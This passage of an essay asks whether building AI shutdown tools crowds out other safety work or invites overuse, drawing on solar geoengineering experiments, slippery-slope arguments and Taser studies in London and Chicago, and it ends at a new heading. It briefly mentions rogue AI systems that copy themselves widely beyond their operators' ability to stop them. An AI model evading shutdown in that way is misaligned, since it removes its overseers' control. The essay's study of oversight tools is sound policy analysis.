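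Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies to optimists who hold that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. First, every safeguard depends on something fallible, and their examples include "physical devices to shut down power". Second, near-perfect safety requires increasing precision, like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, while destruction requires none. Third, even if AI helps with the defence, the balance between safety and danger will fluctuate, and one bad moment may be enough for disaster once the systems are powerful.

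This answer works best if there is no limit to the damage AI could do, because safety would then have to become almost perfect rather than just good enough. Cappelen and colleagues accept in a footnote that if there is a limit, their argument applies only until the climber reaches a height that might kill her. The argument therefore gives someone who thinks AI is already that dangerous no reason to withhold safety measures.

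The second reply, which they call holism, is that the first failure is the wrong thing to focus on. People might learn more from a bad accident than from a mild one, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues support this reply with a case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village is clearly right, even though it makes the first successful attack much larger.

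Cappelen and colleagues respond that AI disasters may not be independent in this way. If AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which will speed up progress and may bring the final catastrophe sooner. They offer no evidence for this empirical claim. This part of the argument bears most directly on shutdown tools, because investors and regulators could treat a working off switch as proof that a company has its systems under control.

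The third reply, mitigation, is to soften the fall, for instance by putting a net under the climber. A shutdown tool fits best here, since its main purpose is to limit damage after something has gone wrong. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation unless it encourages faster development, but they doubt that it can keep pace with very powerful systems. They also worry that it makes the date of failure less predictable, which raises the average damage if damage grows at an increasing rate over time. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A certain failure in year 5 causes 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 has the same average date but causes 41 units on average.

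They do allow for one kind of help that avoids the problem, and accept that it "could be a great idea". Handles fixed to the cliff would let the climber go higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall. A shutdown tool resembles the handles more than the chalk, provided that it works as well on powerful systems as on weak ones. Barnett and colleagues' doubts about stopping a system that has copied itself widely suggest that it may not. A developer who had tested a shutdown only on today's models could easily go on to build a system that it can't stop.

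### Evidence from solar geoengineering

Researchers have directly tested for false reassurance in the debate over solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Critics fear that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions. This concern is separate from whether research on the technology leads to its deployment.

*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk and colleagues, 2016) reports a German experiment in which each participant received €10 to keep or spend on carbon offsets at €1 each. Everyone read about climate change, and some also read about the benefits and risks of spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Among the 658 people in the final sample, those who had read about the spraying bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4 among those who had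 not, but the difference was not statistically significant. After adjusting for participants' attitudes and backgrounds, the increase was about 0.8 offsets and statistically significant. Even people who thought the technology would work did not buy fewer.

An American experiment produced a similar pattern. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 adults how they would vote in a hypothetical ballot on a national carbon tax that would cost the average person about $10 a month. Support was 68.7 per cent among those who had read about solar geoengineering and 65.5 per cent among the rest. This difference too could have been due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after adjustment, which put it at 3.5 percentage points.

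The safer conclusion from these results is that learning about geoengineering did not make people do noticeably less. They don't show that it makes people do more, because in both studies the significant increase depended on adjusting for answers that participants gave after reading the text, and the text may have influenced those answers. Merk and colleagues also excluded almost half of the people who finished their experiment, mostly for finishing too quickly. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) supports the safer conclusion with a larger experiment, which tested 2,284 Americans, measured real donations as well as opinions, and found evidence against any large effect.

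How solar geoengineering is presented may matter more than whether people hear about it. Cherry and colleagues cite earlier work by Raimi and others, who found that hearing about it did reduce support for cutting emissions when researchers presented it as a major solution to climate change. Politicians who promote an AI "kill switch" as the answer to rogue systems present it in much the same way.

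### Expecting others to slacken

In another experiment, people's expectations of each other caused the damage. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), Andrews, Delton and Kline put online workers into groups of five. Four were citizens with 100 tokens each and one was a policymaker with 60, and each token was worth a cent. A simulated disaster would wipe out everyone's tokens unless the citizens contributed a total of 160. The policymaker could also use geoengineering, which was free, could not backfire and would prevent the disaster if it worked. Only the policymaker knew the chance of success, which ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. The citizens learned whether the policymaker had used it, then decided how much to contribute.

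The citizens contributed about the same either way. In *Climate Games*, Andrews and colleagues describe a second version in which some citizens did not know the range of possible odds, and these citizens did not contribute less either. But although using the technology could only have helped, just 39 per cent of policymakers used it when its chance of success was 10 per cent, compared with 99 per cent when the chance was 90 per cent.

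Policymakers' fear that citizens will become complacent can explain this pattern. Suppose a policymaker thinks the citizens have an 80 per cent chance of contributing enough without geoengineering, but only a 50 per cent chance if they think it might save them. At the lowest odds, when geoengineering has a 10 per cent chance of working, using it would appear to reduce the group's chance of survival from 80 to 55 per cent. At the highest odds, it would appear to raise that chance to 95 per cent, because the technology would probably work whatever the citizens did. If the citizens don't slacken, using it at the lowest odds raises their chance from 80 to 82 per cent. Some policymakers may have thought a 10 per cent chance wasn't worth the trouble, but Andrews and colleagues attribute the result to mistaken distrust of the citizens.

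Warnings about crowding out can themselves do harm. An official who expects developers to become careless might refuse to build an AI shutdown tool, or might keep it secret. If the developers would have stayed careful anyway, the official has given up a useful tool without making anyone more careful.

The experiment closest to testing the effect of readiness is more worrying. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, varied how effective geoengineering was and how certain its effects were. Players generally cooperated more on cutting emissions when the technology was available, but their cooperation fell significantly as it became more effective and less uncertain. Players with the most to gain from geoengineering tended to do less to cut emissions, while those it might hurt did more to reduce its role. Building and testing a shutdown tool makes it more effective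 and more certain, so a vague proposal for a kill switch might not affect other safety work, while a proven one might weaken it. However, cooperation in the experiment fell from a raised level, and crowding out would require it to fall below the level without the technology.

These experiments are weak evidence of how AI companies would behave. The participants were members of the public who spent small sums or expressed opinions, whereas a developer would earn money by relaxing its precautions. Merk and colleagues say their results don't establish how policymakers and interest groups would behave. They also suspect that people bought more offsets because they saw geoengineering as a threat and wanted to prevent its use. A developer has a similar reason to invest in prevention, since a shutdown would cut off its income. That incentive would be stronger if a regulator, rather than the developer,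 controlled the shutdown.

### What would count as crowding out in AI

Budgets can mislead researchers about whether preparing a shutdown crowds out other responses. A company's alignment spending might rise from $80 million to $90 million after it builds a shutdown system, while alignment's share of the safety budget falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The shutdown system has crowded out alignment work only if alignment would have received more than $90 million without it. If California adopts its panel's recommendation that developers of large systems prove they can shut those systems down, researchers could test for this by comparing companies just above and just below the size limit, before and after the law takes effect. Because there are so few large developers, researchers would probably detect only big changes.

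Researchers could use staffing data to detect some effects that don't show up in budgets, such as a company moving its most experienced alignment researchers to shutdown work and replacing them with beginners. The best test of false reassurance would be whether companies shorten their testing or skip stages of a release once they have a working shutdown tool.

Researchers could examine emergency plans to see whether rehearsing shutdowns has narrowed the options. A plan may list account suspension, isolation, a backup model and a full shutdown, but they would also need to know who is responsible for each measure and when staff last rehearsed it. If every rehearsal over three years ended in a full shutdown, staff would have little practice with the other measures, even though the plan lists them.

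Gruetzemacher describes how different responses might fit together but doesn't measure whether preparing one reduces effort on another, and Cappelen and colleagues argue entirely from hypothetical cases. The case for crowding out in AI therefore rests on reasoning and on experiments about the climate. Those experiments provide little evidence that just hearing about an emergency measure makes the public complacent. They are more compatible with the possibility that a proven tool weakens other efforts, particularly among people who profit from taking risks.

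## Does research into an emergency measure lead to its deployment? The case of solar geoengineering

The form of solar geoengineering scientists discuss most is stratospheric aerosol injection, which would cool the Earth by spreading tiny reflective particles through the upper atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do.

Supporters of research into solar geoengineering are often thinking of an emergency. Hamilton (2012), in *Ethical anxieties about geoengineering*, lists three common justifications: geoengineering could buy time, could give governments a response to a climate emergency, and may make the most economic sense. Critics reply that a stopgap could last much longer than intended. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, warns that it could commit people to "centuries of path dependence".

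These critics have been asking for thirty years whether research leads to use, while most of the argument about AI kill switches is recent and concerns whether they would work. The critics also had reason to concentrate on research, since it is the only step anyone can yet prevent. The technology for delivering the particles is still largely conceptual, as Gilman points out in *Hazy Ideas*. AI companies, by contrast, could already suspend accounts and withdraw models when legislators began to argue about kill switches.

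Much of the debate consists of slippery slope arguments, in which people oppose a first step because they think it makes a later, worse step likely. *Is Geoengineering Research Objectionable* (2021), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, describes objections of this kind to a small experiment planned in Sweden. The experiment itself was probably harmless, but objectors worried that larger experiments might follow and that people might lose interest in cutting emissions if they expected a cheap technical fix.

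### How research could gather momentum

In *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change* (1996), the philosopher Dale Jamieson warned that research often turns into development without anyone making a clear-headed decision. One reason he gave was that people in his society seemed to believe that whatever can be done should be done, and dismissed anyone who disagreed as a Luddite. The other was that a research programme creates a community of researchers who want their technology to succeed. Because these researchers are the experts, politicians find it hard to reject their advice, and people often examine the ethical questions only when it is too late to turn back.

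Jamieson's argument depends on three premises: research must produce both a usable technology and a lobby for it, the lobby and a general faith in technology must be strong enough to overcome caution, and the resulting deployment must be unwarranted. The faith in technology is the weakest part, because a society that held it would deploy everything it invented, and ours does not. The lobby is more plausible, and Jamieson says such lobbies are well documented in medicine. But a lobby's existence shows only that deployment has determined supporters, who may still lose the argument.

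AI shutdown tools have a weaker lobby of this kind. Many of the engineers who build them have a reason to want the tools to exist but not to be used, because they work for companies that would lose income from a shutdown. A government agency with its own shutdown staff would be more like the research community Jamieson describes.

Jamieson nevertheless supported geoengineering research, without enthusiasm, because geoengineering might one day be the lesser of two evils. He wanted ethical review at every stage instead of at the end, and pointed to the Human Genome Project, which spent four to six per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social studies. Jamieson (2022) later wrote that he didn't think anyone had adequately addressed the issues he had raised.

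A lobby is only one way research might lead to deployment. Tang (2023), in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, describes five. Research can make a technology cheaper and leave people unwilling to waste what they have spent, make the technology seem normal, change who holds power, create hype, or advance development in small steps. Small steps are the easiest to imagine for AI. A regulator that has suspended accounts without trouble may find it natural to withdraw a model and then to close a data centre, which it would never have done first. Tang claims only that the future is too uncertain to rule out any of the five, not that any will happen.

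### Arming the future

Interest in geoengineering revived in 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, proposed exploring it because efforts to cut emissions had been so unsuccessful. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, sets out the reasoning in nine steps, which reduce to five:

1. Cutting emissions is the best response to climate change, but governments have made little progress and probably won't make much soon.
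2. People may therefore have to choose one day between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
3. Both would be bad, but geoengineering would be less bad.
4. Nobody will be able to choose geoengineering in time unless serious research starts soon.
5. Scientists should therefore start that research now.

The same argument works for AI if "making AI safe" replaces "cutting emissions" and "an emergency shutdown" replaces "geoengineering". The AI version is close to Gruetzemacher's case for preparing society to contain an escaped system.

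Gardiner thinks the argument is much less decisive than it looks. Its weakest point is the move from the fourth step to the conclusion. Even if research is the only way to have geoengineering available, having it available may not be the best way to help the people who will face the emergency. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull the child out, but someone who only expects that a child might one day fall in has time to build a wall around the pond. Similarly, governments that expect a climate emergency could pay for a crash programme on cheap clean energy, stockpile solar panels or plan help for refugees.

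Gardiner also objects that research may help to cause the emergency, by making politicians feel less pressure to cut emissions. The argument for arming the future assumes that this won't happen. This objection is the weakest part of his case, since the experiments on geoengineering and public complacency found little sign of such an effect. He also worries that large projects tend to continue once started, because people want to justify what they have spent and new institutions form to promote the work. It may therefore be easier to stop a project before it begins.

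Gardiner argues against preparing for the worst by imagining a family that fears climate chaos. The parents take their children out of school, train them to fight and build a fortified camp. If there was still time to prevent the chaos, they would be evading their responsibility. But the example works because the preparation takes over the family's life. A family that kept a fortnight's food in the cellar could still send its children to school and campaign for lower emissions. Gardiner's objections are much stronger against a government that makes emergency research its main policy than against one that runs a modest programme alongside other measures.

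Gardiner's point about responsibility for the emergency is the part of his argument that applies best to AI. He says that people who endanger others through their own moral failure owe them more than a bad way out. They should also help the victims find better options and compensate them. The generation that emits the carbon is mostly not the one that would have to decide about geoengineering, whereas the same AI company may build both the dangerous system and the switch that turns it off. Providing a working switch would not settle what that company owes to hospitals that lose their systems when someone uses the switch.

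### When testing turns into use

Other critics worry less about how deployment might start than about whether anyone could stop it. Cairns (2014), in *Climate geoengineering*, applies to geoengineering the research on how older technologies became hard to abandon, which describes positive feedbacks like the one in Arthur's model of competing technologies. Cairns also discusses cognitive lock-in, which could occur before anyone has built anything, and in which people become so used to one way of seeing a problem that they stop considering other solutions.

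Cairns's argument has two premises: that such feedbacks have made technologies hard to reverse in the past, and that geoengineering is open to the same feedbacks. The second premise is weaker because historians of lock-in study technologies that spread more than the many that researchers dropped, so their examples may make lock-in look more common than it is. Cairns acknowledges that scholars dispute the concept.

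The political theorist Catriona McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* (2019), explains how research could lead to lock-in. The first large programme would attract money that rivals then couldn't get. Its scientists would learn how to improve their method, which would make untried methods look worse. People would get used to the programme, and children might grow up thinking of a hazier sky as normal. Countries would also speed up their research when they saw others doing it, as they did in the nuclear arms race.

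McKinnon describes another way research could lead to deployment, one specific to geoengineering. Scientists can test particles in a laboratory and then over a small area, but they can learn how the method affects the whole planet only by using it on the whole planet, so that experiment would also be a deployment. A research programme could pass this point without any government having decided to cool the Earth for the next hundred years.

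Stopping the spraying could then be dangerous. The particles would offset the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. Suppose they offset 1.5 degrees of warming that would otherwise have built up over 60 years. If war or sabotage ended the spraying, most of that warming could arrive within a few years, too fast for farmers or forests to adapt. Researchers call this termination shock. Two prominent geoengineering researchers have argued that fairly simple policies could reduce the risk, but McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, replies that their argument depends on extremely optimistic assumptions about international trust and cooperation.

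McKinnon borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue to decide whether research itself calls for precautions. People should act against a danger without waiting for a precise probability if the losses could be massive, they understand how the losses would happen, and they can see the necessary conditions building up. Termination shock could cause massive losses, and McKinnon thinks people understand lock-in well enough. Her weakest premise is that the conditions for lock-in are building up, which she says is an empirical question and far from settled.

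McKinnon wants rules that would let an oversight body slow or shut down a research programme as soon as signs of lock-in appeared, but she doesn't ask for a moratorium on research. Without such rules, she argues, the present generation would wrong later ones even if everything turned out well, just as a drunk driver does wrong even if he hits no one. Her remedy is itself a prepared means of stopping something, so the oversight body might also use it too readily.

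Engineers can test most AI shutdown tools without the test turning into use. They can shut down one server for ten minutes, see what happens and start it again, then repeat this with a group of servers and later with a whole model at a quiet hour. A worldwide halt to AI development is more like geoengineering. Governments could test inspections in one country, but they would have to call a halt to find out whether every major power would obey it.

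### What a slippery slope argument must prove

In *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, the philosopher Daniel Callies (2019) argues that such an argument justifies abandoning research only if research will lead to deployment and there are decisive moral reasons against deployment. Serious reasons wouldn't be enough. There are serious reasons not to amputate a patient's leg, but a surgeon should still do it if gangrene will otherwise kill the patient.

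Callies doubts the premise that research will lead to deployment. He points out that only about one in nine compounds in the pharmaceutical industry gets from research to development, and that South Africa built a working nuclear bomb and then dismantled it. He also doubts the premise that the reasons against deployment are decisive. He argues that nobody yet knows enough about the effects of geoengineering to say that it would always be wrong, and that more research may be the only way to find out.

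The claim that research *will* lead to deployment is the weaker premise, since a single abandoned technology shows that deployment isn't inevitable. But Callies's examples do little to show that deployment is unlikely. A one-in-nine chance would be alarming if the result were a catastrophe, and South Africa is unusual among the countries that have built nuclear weapons in having given them up. Callies accepts that momentum toward deployment is possible and proposes safeguards, including a regulator that must approve the move from the laboratory to field trials and then the move to small-scale deployment.

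The premise about decisive reasons fails for AI. Almost nobody believes that shutting down an AI system is always wrong, and people build shutdown tools because they expect some uses to be right. A slippery slope argument against these tools would therefore have to show that officials who have them will shut down systems when they shouldn't, not just that they will shut down systems more often.

Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, argues that Callies applies the wrong standard. Few critics can seriously mean that deployment is inevitable, even though Jamieson called the process inexorable. Andow reads momentum more charitably, to mean that the decision to deploy no longer responds properly to moral reasons against it. This problem arises if research would lead to deployment whatever a review found, but not if deployment follows an honest review.

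His version of the argument has two premises. The first is that an unregulated research programme poses a credible threat of creating this kind of momentum and ending in catastrophe. The second is that people who face a credible threat of catastrophe should take precautions, which may include giving up the activity that poses it. It follows that nobody should set up a serious research programme unless effective rules can keep the momentum in check.

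This explains why critics talk about a slope. If scientists knew that research had a 10 per cent chance of causing 1,000 units of damage, they could count 100 units against it and compare that with the benefits. Andow's argument applies when nobody knows the chance. It also changes what researchers should investigate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported "low agreement" in 2022 about whether research would create a slippery slope. Andow replies that the panel should have assessed whether there was a credible threat of one, which is a lower standard.

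Andow defends neither premise and says that both need careful scrutiny. The precautionary principle is the weaker of the two, because doing without geoengineering might also end in catastrophe. Anyone who applied the principle to both dangers would have to avoid research and also continue it. The same difficulty is sharper for AI. A government may be unable to stop a dangerous system without a shutdown tool, but it may misuse the tool if it has one, and both threats are credible. McKinnon's approach avoids part of the problem by comparing research under strict rules with research under loose ones, rather than with no research. A government could likewise accept the need for an AI shutdown tool and still be cautious about the powers that come with it.

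### Handing over a tool that others may misuse

The people researching geoengineering today will probably not be the ones who decide whether to use it. In 2013 the economists Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz modelled this problem as one generation deciding whether to give the next a tool that it may overuse. An invented example shows when withholding the tool would be rational.

Suppose the next generation has a 20 per cent chance of facing a severe climate, in which the tool would prevent 100 units of damage. In a milder climate, using it would do 40 units more harm than good. If the next generation used the tool only in a severe climate, handing it over would prevent 20 units of damage on average (0.2 × 100).

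Now let m be the probability that the next generation would use the tool in a mild climate, perhaps because an industry had grown up around it. The average value of handing it over becomes

V = 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × m × 40 = 20 − 32m

The present generation should withhold the tool if m is above 62.5 per cent. If m were 80 per cent, for example, handing the tool over would do 5.6 units of harm on average. The present generation could reach this conclusion even if it believed the tool would be extremely valuable in an emergency.

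Cutting emissions strengthens the case for withholding the tool from the next generation. If the chance of a severe climate fell from 20 to 10 per cent, the next generation would need the tool less often and have more opportunities to misuse it, so handing it over would do 18.8 units of harm on average.

The case for withholding is much weaker if the next generation could build the tool itself. McKinnon describes an argument that a world without good research might deploy an untested technology in desperation. Suppose an improvised tool would prevent only 50 units of damage in a severe climate and do 80 units of harm in a mild one. If the climate were mild, the next generation would use it only 40 per cent of the time, because it would be harder to use. It would still do 15.6 units of net harm on average. Withholding the better tool would then make sense only if the next generation had less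 than about a 36 per cent chance of improvising one.

McKinnon isn't persuaded that a well-tested tool would be safer. A ruthless government might use geoengineering to keep an unfair share of power and resources, and a tested technology would serve it better because it would work. Better engineering reduces the harm if misuse is a mistake, as the case for testing assumes, but may increase it if misuse is deliberate.

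Handing over the tool with rules about its use can be better than either withholding it or handing it over without rules. Suppose the present generation also hands over an approval process that blocks half of the unjustified uses and a tenth of the justified ones. With m at 80 per cent, the justified uses then add 18 units on average and the unjustified ones subtract 12.8, a net gain of 5.2. Withholding the tool successfully yields zero, and handing it over without rules loses 5.6. The gain from rules depends heavily on whether the next generation could abolish the approval process.

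A government that prepares AI shutdown powers faces a similar choice, except that its successor may take over after the next election instead of in fifty years. Improvisation also matters more with AI, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. Refusing to prepare narrow tools might therefore prevent little misuse, since a reckless government could find other powers. A worldwide halt is much harder to improvise because it requires control over advanced chips and agreements with other countries. Declining to build that capacity could stop a reckless successor from using it, but would also leave a careful successor without it.

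### An uphill struggle

So far, geoengineering has not moved quickly towards deployment. Bellamy and Healey, in *‘Slippery slope’ or ‘uphill struggle’?* (2018), observed that the technologies were hardly closer to readiness than when Crutzen called for research more than ten years earlier. They brought 16 experts from government, industry, universities and campaign groups to London for a day and asked them to imagine the next twenty years. The experts worked in four groups on four technologies, two that would reflect sunlight and two that would remove carbon dioxide from the air.

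The groups foresaw many obstacles, including technical uncertainty, disputes over who would compensate countries that lost their rain, and the difficulty of reaching international agreement. Of the two groups that discussed stratospheric aerosol injection, one doubted that anyone would ever use it but expected research to continue, and the other thought more research would increase uncertainty instead of knowledge. Bellamy and Healey concluded that geoengineering faced an uphill struggle more than a slippery slope, and that governments should encourage responsible research as well as restrain it.

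This is modest evidence, because it consists of guesses that sixteen people, most of them British, made in a single day about only the next twenty years. The participants also saw ways for a government to avoid the usual obstacles to deployment. One group suggested that a small island state might deploy aerosols as an act of civil disobedience, to draw attention to rising seas, and that China could act at short notice because it already has weather modification programmes. Bellamy and Healey say that concerns about a slippery slope still deserve attention.

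Harvard University's SCoPEx project, an outdoor experiment, is a more concrete example. McKinnon expected it to take place within a year or two of her article. The team planned a first test flight in Sweden, a plan that drew objections in 2021, but the flight never happened and Harvard later cancelled the project. A well-known research programme at a rich university failed to reach even a small field test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that research inevitably leads to deployment.

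The cancellation is weaker evidence about whether research makes deployment more likely. Momentum is supposed to come from money already spent, institutions and habit, and SCoPEx ended before it had much of any of them. The objectors may also have helped to prevent the outcome they predicted. If people stop projects because they fear that research will lead to deployment, a history of stopped projects can't show that the fear was groundless. Outdoor research didn't end with SCoPEx either, and in 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced funding for small outdoor experiments.

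### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI shutdown differs from solar geoengineering in ways that affect each of these arguments.

| | Solar geoengineering | AI shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Time from research to use | Probably many years | Minutes for an account or a hosted model once the tool is ready; unknown for a worldwide halt |
| Who could act alone | Perhaps one country, such as the United States or China | A developer, for its own model; nobody, for a worldwide halt |
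| Whether people can undo it | They can stop spraying but may be unable to restore the old climate | They can restart the system but can't recover what the shutdown cost |
| Danger in ending it | Rapid warming if it ends suddenly | The original danger returns, if it was real |

Geoengineering is slow enough for opponents to intervene several times between the first experiment and deployment, as they did with SCoPEx. A regulator like the one Callies proposes could refuse permission at each stage. Once an AI shutdown tool is ready, an official can use it the same afternoon, with no further stages at which to refuse permission. Anyone who wants to prevent misuse therefore has to win the argument before the tool is ready or accept having very little time to object.

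Gilman fears that a single powerful country could cool the planet for its own benefit. The most drastic form of geoengineering may therefore need very little agreement, while the most drastic AI measure needs more agreement than any other. McKinnon's comparison with the nuclear arms race doesn't apply to AI shutdowns. A country that sees its rival researching geoengineering has a reason to speed up its own programme, but a country that sees its rival shutting down AI may prefer to carry on and take the lead. An AI shutdown in one country is therefore less likely than geoengineering research to prompt others to follow, although governments could still copy each other's laws.

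Solar geoengineering and AI shutdowns differ most in lock-in. Once people had relied on geoengineering for decades, the danger of termination shock would give them a strong reason to continue it. Lifting a brief AI shutdown brings back the earlier risk, but that risk usually hasn't grown during the shutdown, as hidden warming does during geoengineering. A long halt to AI development might be different, because chips and ideas could accumulate and make progress very sudden when work resumed.

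For ordinary shutdowns, termination shock more closely resembles the effect of switching the AI off. Gilman compares a planet that relies on geoengineering to a diabetic who can't survive without insulin. Hospitals and banks may come to rely on AI in a similar way, and the longer they do, the more harm a shutdown will cause. Dependence on geoengineering would keep that emergency measure in use, whereas dependence on AI would make officials more reluctant to shut it down. McKinnon's argument about lock-in is therefore more worrying when applied to AI itself than to the tools for stopping it.

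Andow's idea of momentum applies best to AI shutdown, because it doesn't depend on particles, decades-long timescales or termination shock. Researchers can also measure it. Suppose a shutdown agency runs 40 surprise exercises and, in half of them, gives its staff strong evidence partway through that the alarm is false. If the staff complete the shutdown in 18 of those 20 exercises and in 19 of the other 20, the evidence has made almost no difference. If they complete it in 3 of the 20 exercises with the evidence and in 19 of the 20 without it, they are still responding to reasons against acting, even if the agency uses its tool far more often than it did before it was ready.

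## Were emergency tools in other fields used more once they were ready?

Police forces, governments, stock exchanges and electricity companies have had emergency tools for years, and many record how often they use them. Solar geoengineering can't provide this evidence because nobody has a system ready to use. But it is hard to tell whether these organizations use a tool because it is ready or because they have more emergencies.

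### Why counting isn't enough

Places that expect emergencies prepare for them, so those with more emergency tools may use them more often even if having the tools doesn't make their use more likely. For example, a mountain town may own ten snowploughs and use them on sixty days a year, while a seaside town that sees snow twice a year owns none. Giving the seaside town ten ploughs would not lead it to plough on sixty days a year, because it would still get little snow.

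Comparing the same place before and after it adopts a tool has a similar weakness, since people often buy a tool when trouble is already growing. Police use of Tasers, hand-held weapons that disable a person with an electric shock, is an example. The Washington State Patrol recorded 269 uses of force in 2005, the year before it adopted Tasers, and 469 in 2007, the year after. Counts also rose in Orlando, Florida, but fell in Austin, Texas. Ba and Grogger (2018), who compile these figures in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, warn that the figures don't prove anything about Tasers. More crime or a more violent drug trade could also explain an increase.

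Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning the tool at random. If they can't, they can check whether behaviour also changed in a similar group whose access to the tool stayed the same.

The best evidence on whether having a tool ready increases its use is a London trial of Tasers, because a random draw decided which police shifts had Tasers. A study of Tasers in Chicago ranks next because it has a comparison group. Research on emergency powers compares countries that differ in many other ways, although the COVID-19 pandemic gave them the same emergency at about the same time. The evidence on stock market halts is a mathematical model that trading data broadly support. California's power shutoffs and the long non-use of nuclear weapons are single cases with no comparison, so they can suggest explanations but can't test them.

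### Tasers in London

The City of London Police, which covers the capital's financial district, was the first force in England and Wales to try giving Tasers to more frontline officers. From June 2016 to June 2017, researchers randomly assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 shifts and compared them with 400 shifts without one. *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reports that officers with a Taser used force 48 per cent more often than officers on the comparison shifts. Officers without a Taser who worked alongside them used force 19 per cent more often than the comparison group. Across the police force as a whole, the increase was 23 per cent.

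Hardly any of the extra force came from the Taser itself. The University of Cambridge's *A City of London police officer armed with a Taser* reports that officers drew the weapon nine times in 5,981 incidents and fired it twice. The study also counts handcuffing, physical restraint and CS spray as force. Having the Taser ready therefore led officers to use more force in general.

Barak Ariel, the lead researcher, thinks that the sight of a weapon makes some people aggressive, which psychologists call the weapons effect, and that officers then respond with more force. He points out that injuries to suspects and complaints against the police did not rise, as they might have if officers had started the trouble. Complaints fell from nine on the shifts without Tasers to five on the shifts with them. But officers who feel safer might also enter confrontations they would otherwise have defused by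 talking, and Ariel acknowledges that the trial could not show why anyone acted as they did. He suggests hiding the Taser, which would help if suspects are reacting to the sight of it but not if carrying it makes officers more confrontational.

Officers suffered six assaults on shifts with a Taser and three on shifts without. The researchers argue that this doubling is significant, but nine assaults are too few to show much. If each assault were equally likely on either kind of shift, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time.

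The Police Federation of England and Wales, the officers' staff association, also objected to the trial. In *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*, its vice chair, Ché Donald, says that the City of London Police is small and unusual and that officers with Tasers attend more dangerous incidents. Assigning shifts at random doesn't remove the second problem, because a dispatcher who knows which officer has the Taser can still send that officer to the more dangerous incidents. This could explain why Taser officers used more force than their colleagues. It explains the 23 per cent increase across the whole police force less well, because moving dangerous incidents from one officer to another shouldn't change the total.

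The London trial can't show whether Tasers replace something deadlier, because most British officers don't carry a gun.

### Tasers in Chicago

Chicago's police do carry guns. Until March 2010, the department issued Tasers only to sergeants and field training officers, whom Ba and Grogger group together as sergeants. It then gave about 400 Tasers to patrol officers, aiming to put one in every car. Sergeants could use Tasers throughout, so Ba and Grogger used them as the comparison group. Anything else that changed how often the police used force, such as a rise in crime, should have changed how often sergeants used it too.

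The table gives the average number of incidents in which police reported using force, per 100 officers per month.

| | January 2005 to February 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All force, patrol officers | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| All force, sergeants | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| Taser, patrol officers | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Taser, sergeants | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
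| Firearm, patrol officers | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Firearm, sergeants | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

After March 2010, patrol officers' use of force rose by 0.53 incidents. Sergeants' use rose by 0.25, although their access to Tasers had not changed. Ba and Grogger attribute the difference, about 0.28, to the patrol officers' new Tasers. That is an increase of just over 10 per cent, about half of what a simple before-and-after comparison would show. The estimate is uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than most researchers use.

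Ba and Grogger explain the increase by imagining an officer who compares how long each way of making an arrest takes and how likely it is to lead to injury or a reprimand. A Taser can be safer for her than a struggle, so she has a reason to use it instead of her hands. It can also be quicker than talking, so she has a reason to use it where she would otherwise have used no force. The researchers Alpert and Dunham call over-reliance on the weapon "lazy cop syndrome". The officer's reasoning matches the threshold formula, in which a tool with fewer drawbacks is worth using in weaker cases.

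In late 2012 the department bought a new model of Taser and retrained its officers. By then the manufacturer had added material to the training on the medical dangers and on officers' personal liability for excessive force. Taser use then fell by 0.29 incidents among patrol officers, a drop of more than half, and by the same amount among sergeants. Both groups were retrained at once, so Ba and Grogger have no comparison group and can't say how much of the fall the retraining caused. But the timing fits the idea that people use a tool less when they expect to be held responsible for using it.

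Ba and Grogger estimate that Tasers reduced the total use of force by about 14 per cent in the years after the retraining. Patrol officers' total was almost the same as before they got Tasers, rising only from 2.59 to 2.63 incidents. But sergeants' use of force rose by 0.41 incidents over the same period, and Ba and Grogger assume that patrol officers' use would have risen by the same amount without Tasers. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly before 2010, which supports the assumption, but nobody can check it for the later years.

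Police departments often buy Tasers hoping to shoot fewer people. Ba and Grogger found no significant fall in the use of firearms in either period, and they reached the same conclusion in a shorter article, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). But shootings are rare, which weakens this evidence. The department recorded only 733 incidents involving firearms in eleven years, and the margin of error for the period after the retraining runs from a small increase to a fall of more than three-quarters. In that period, Tasers seemed to replace other kinds of force, both milder and harsher, and officers suffered fewer injuries. Injuries to civilians didn't change significantly.

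The milder tool was therefore partly an addition to the harsher ones, at least at first. The same could happen with AI. A company that can suspend individual accounts might withdraw whole models just as often as before, and also suspend accounts in cases where it would once have sent a warning.

### Emergency powers in constitutions

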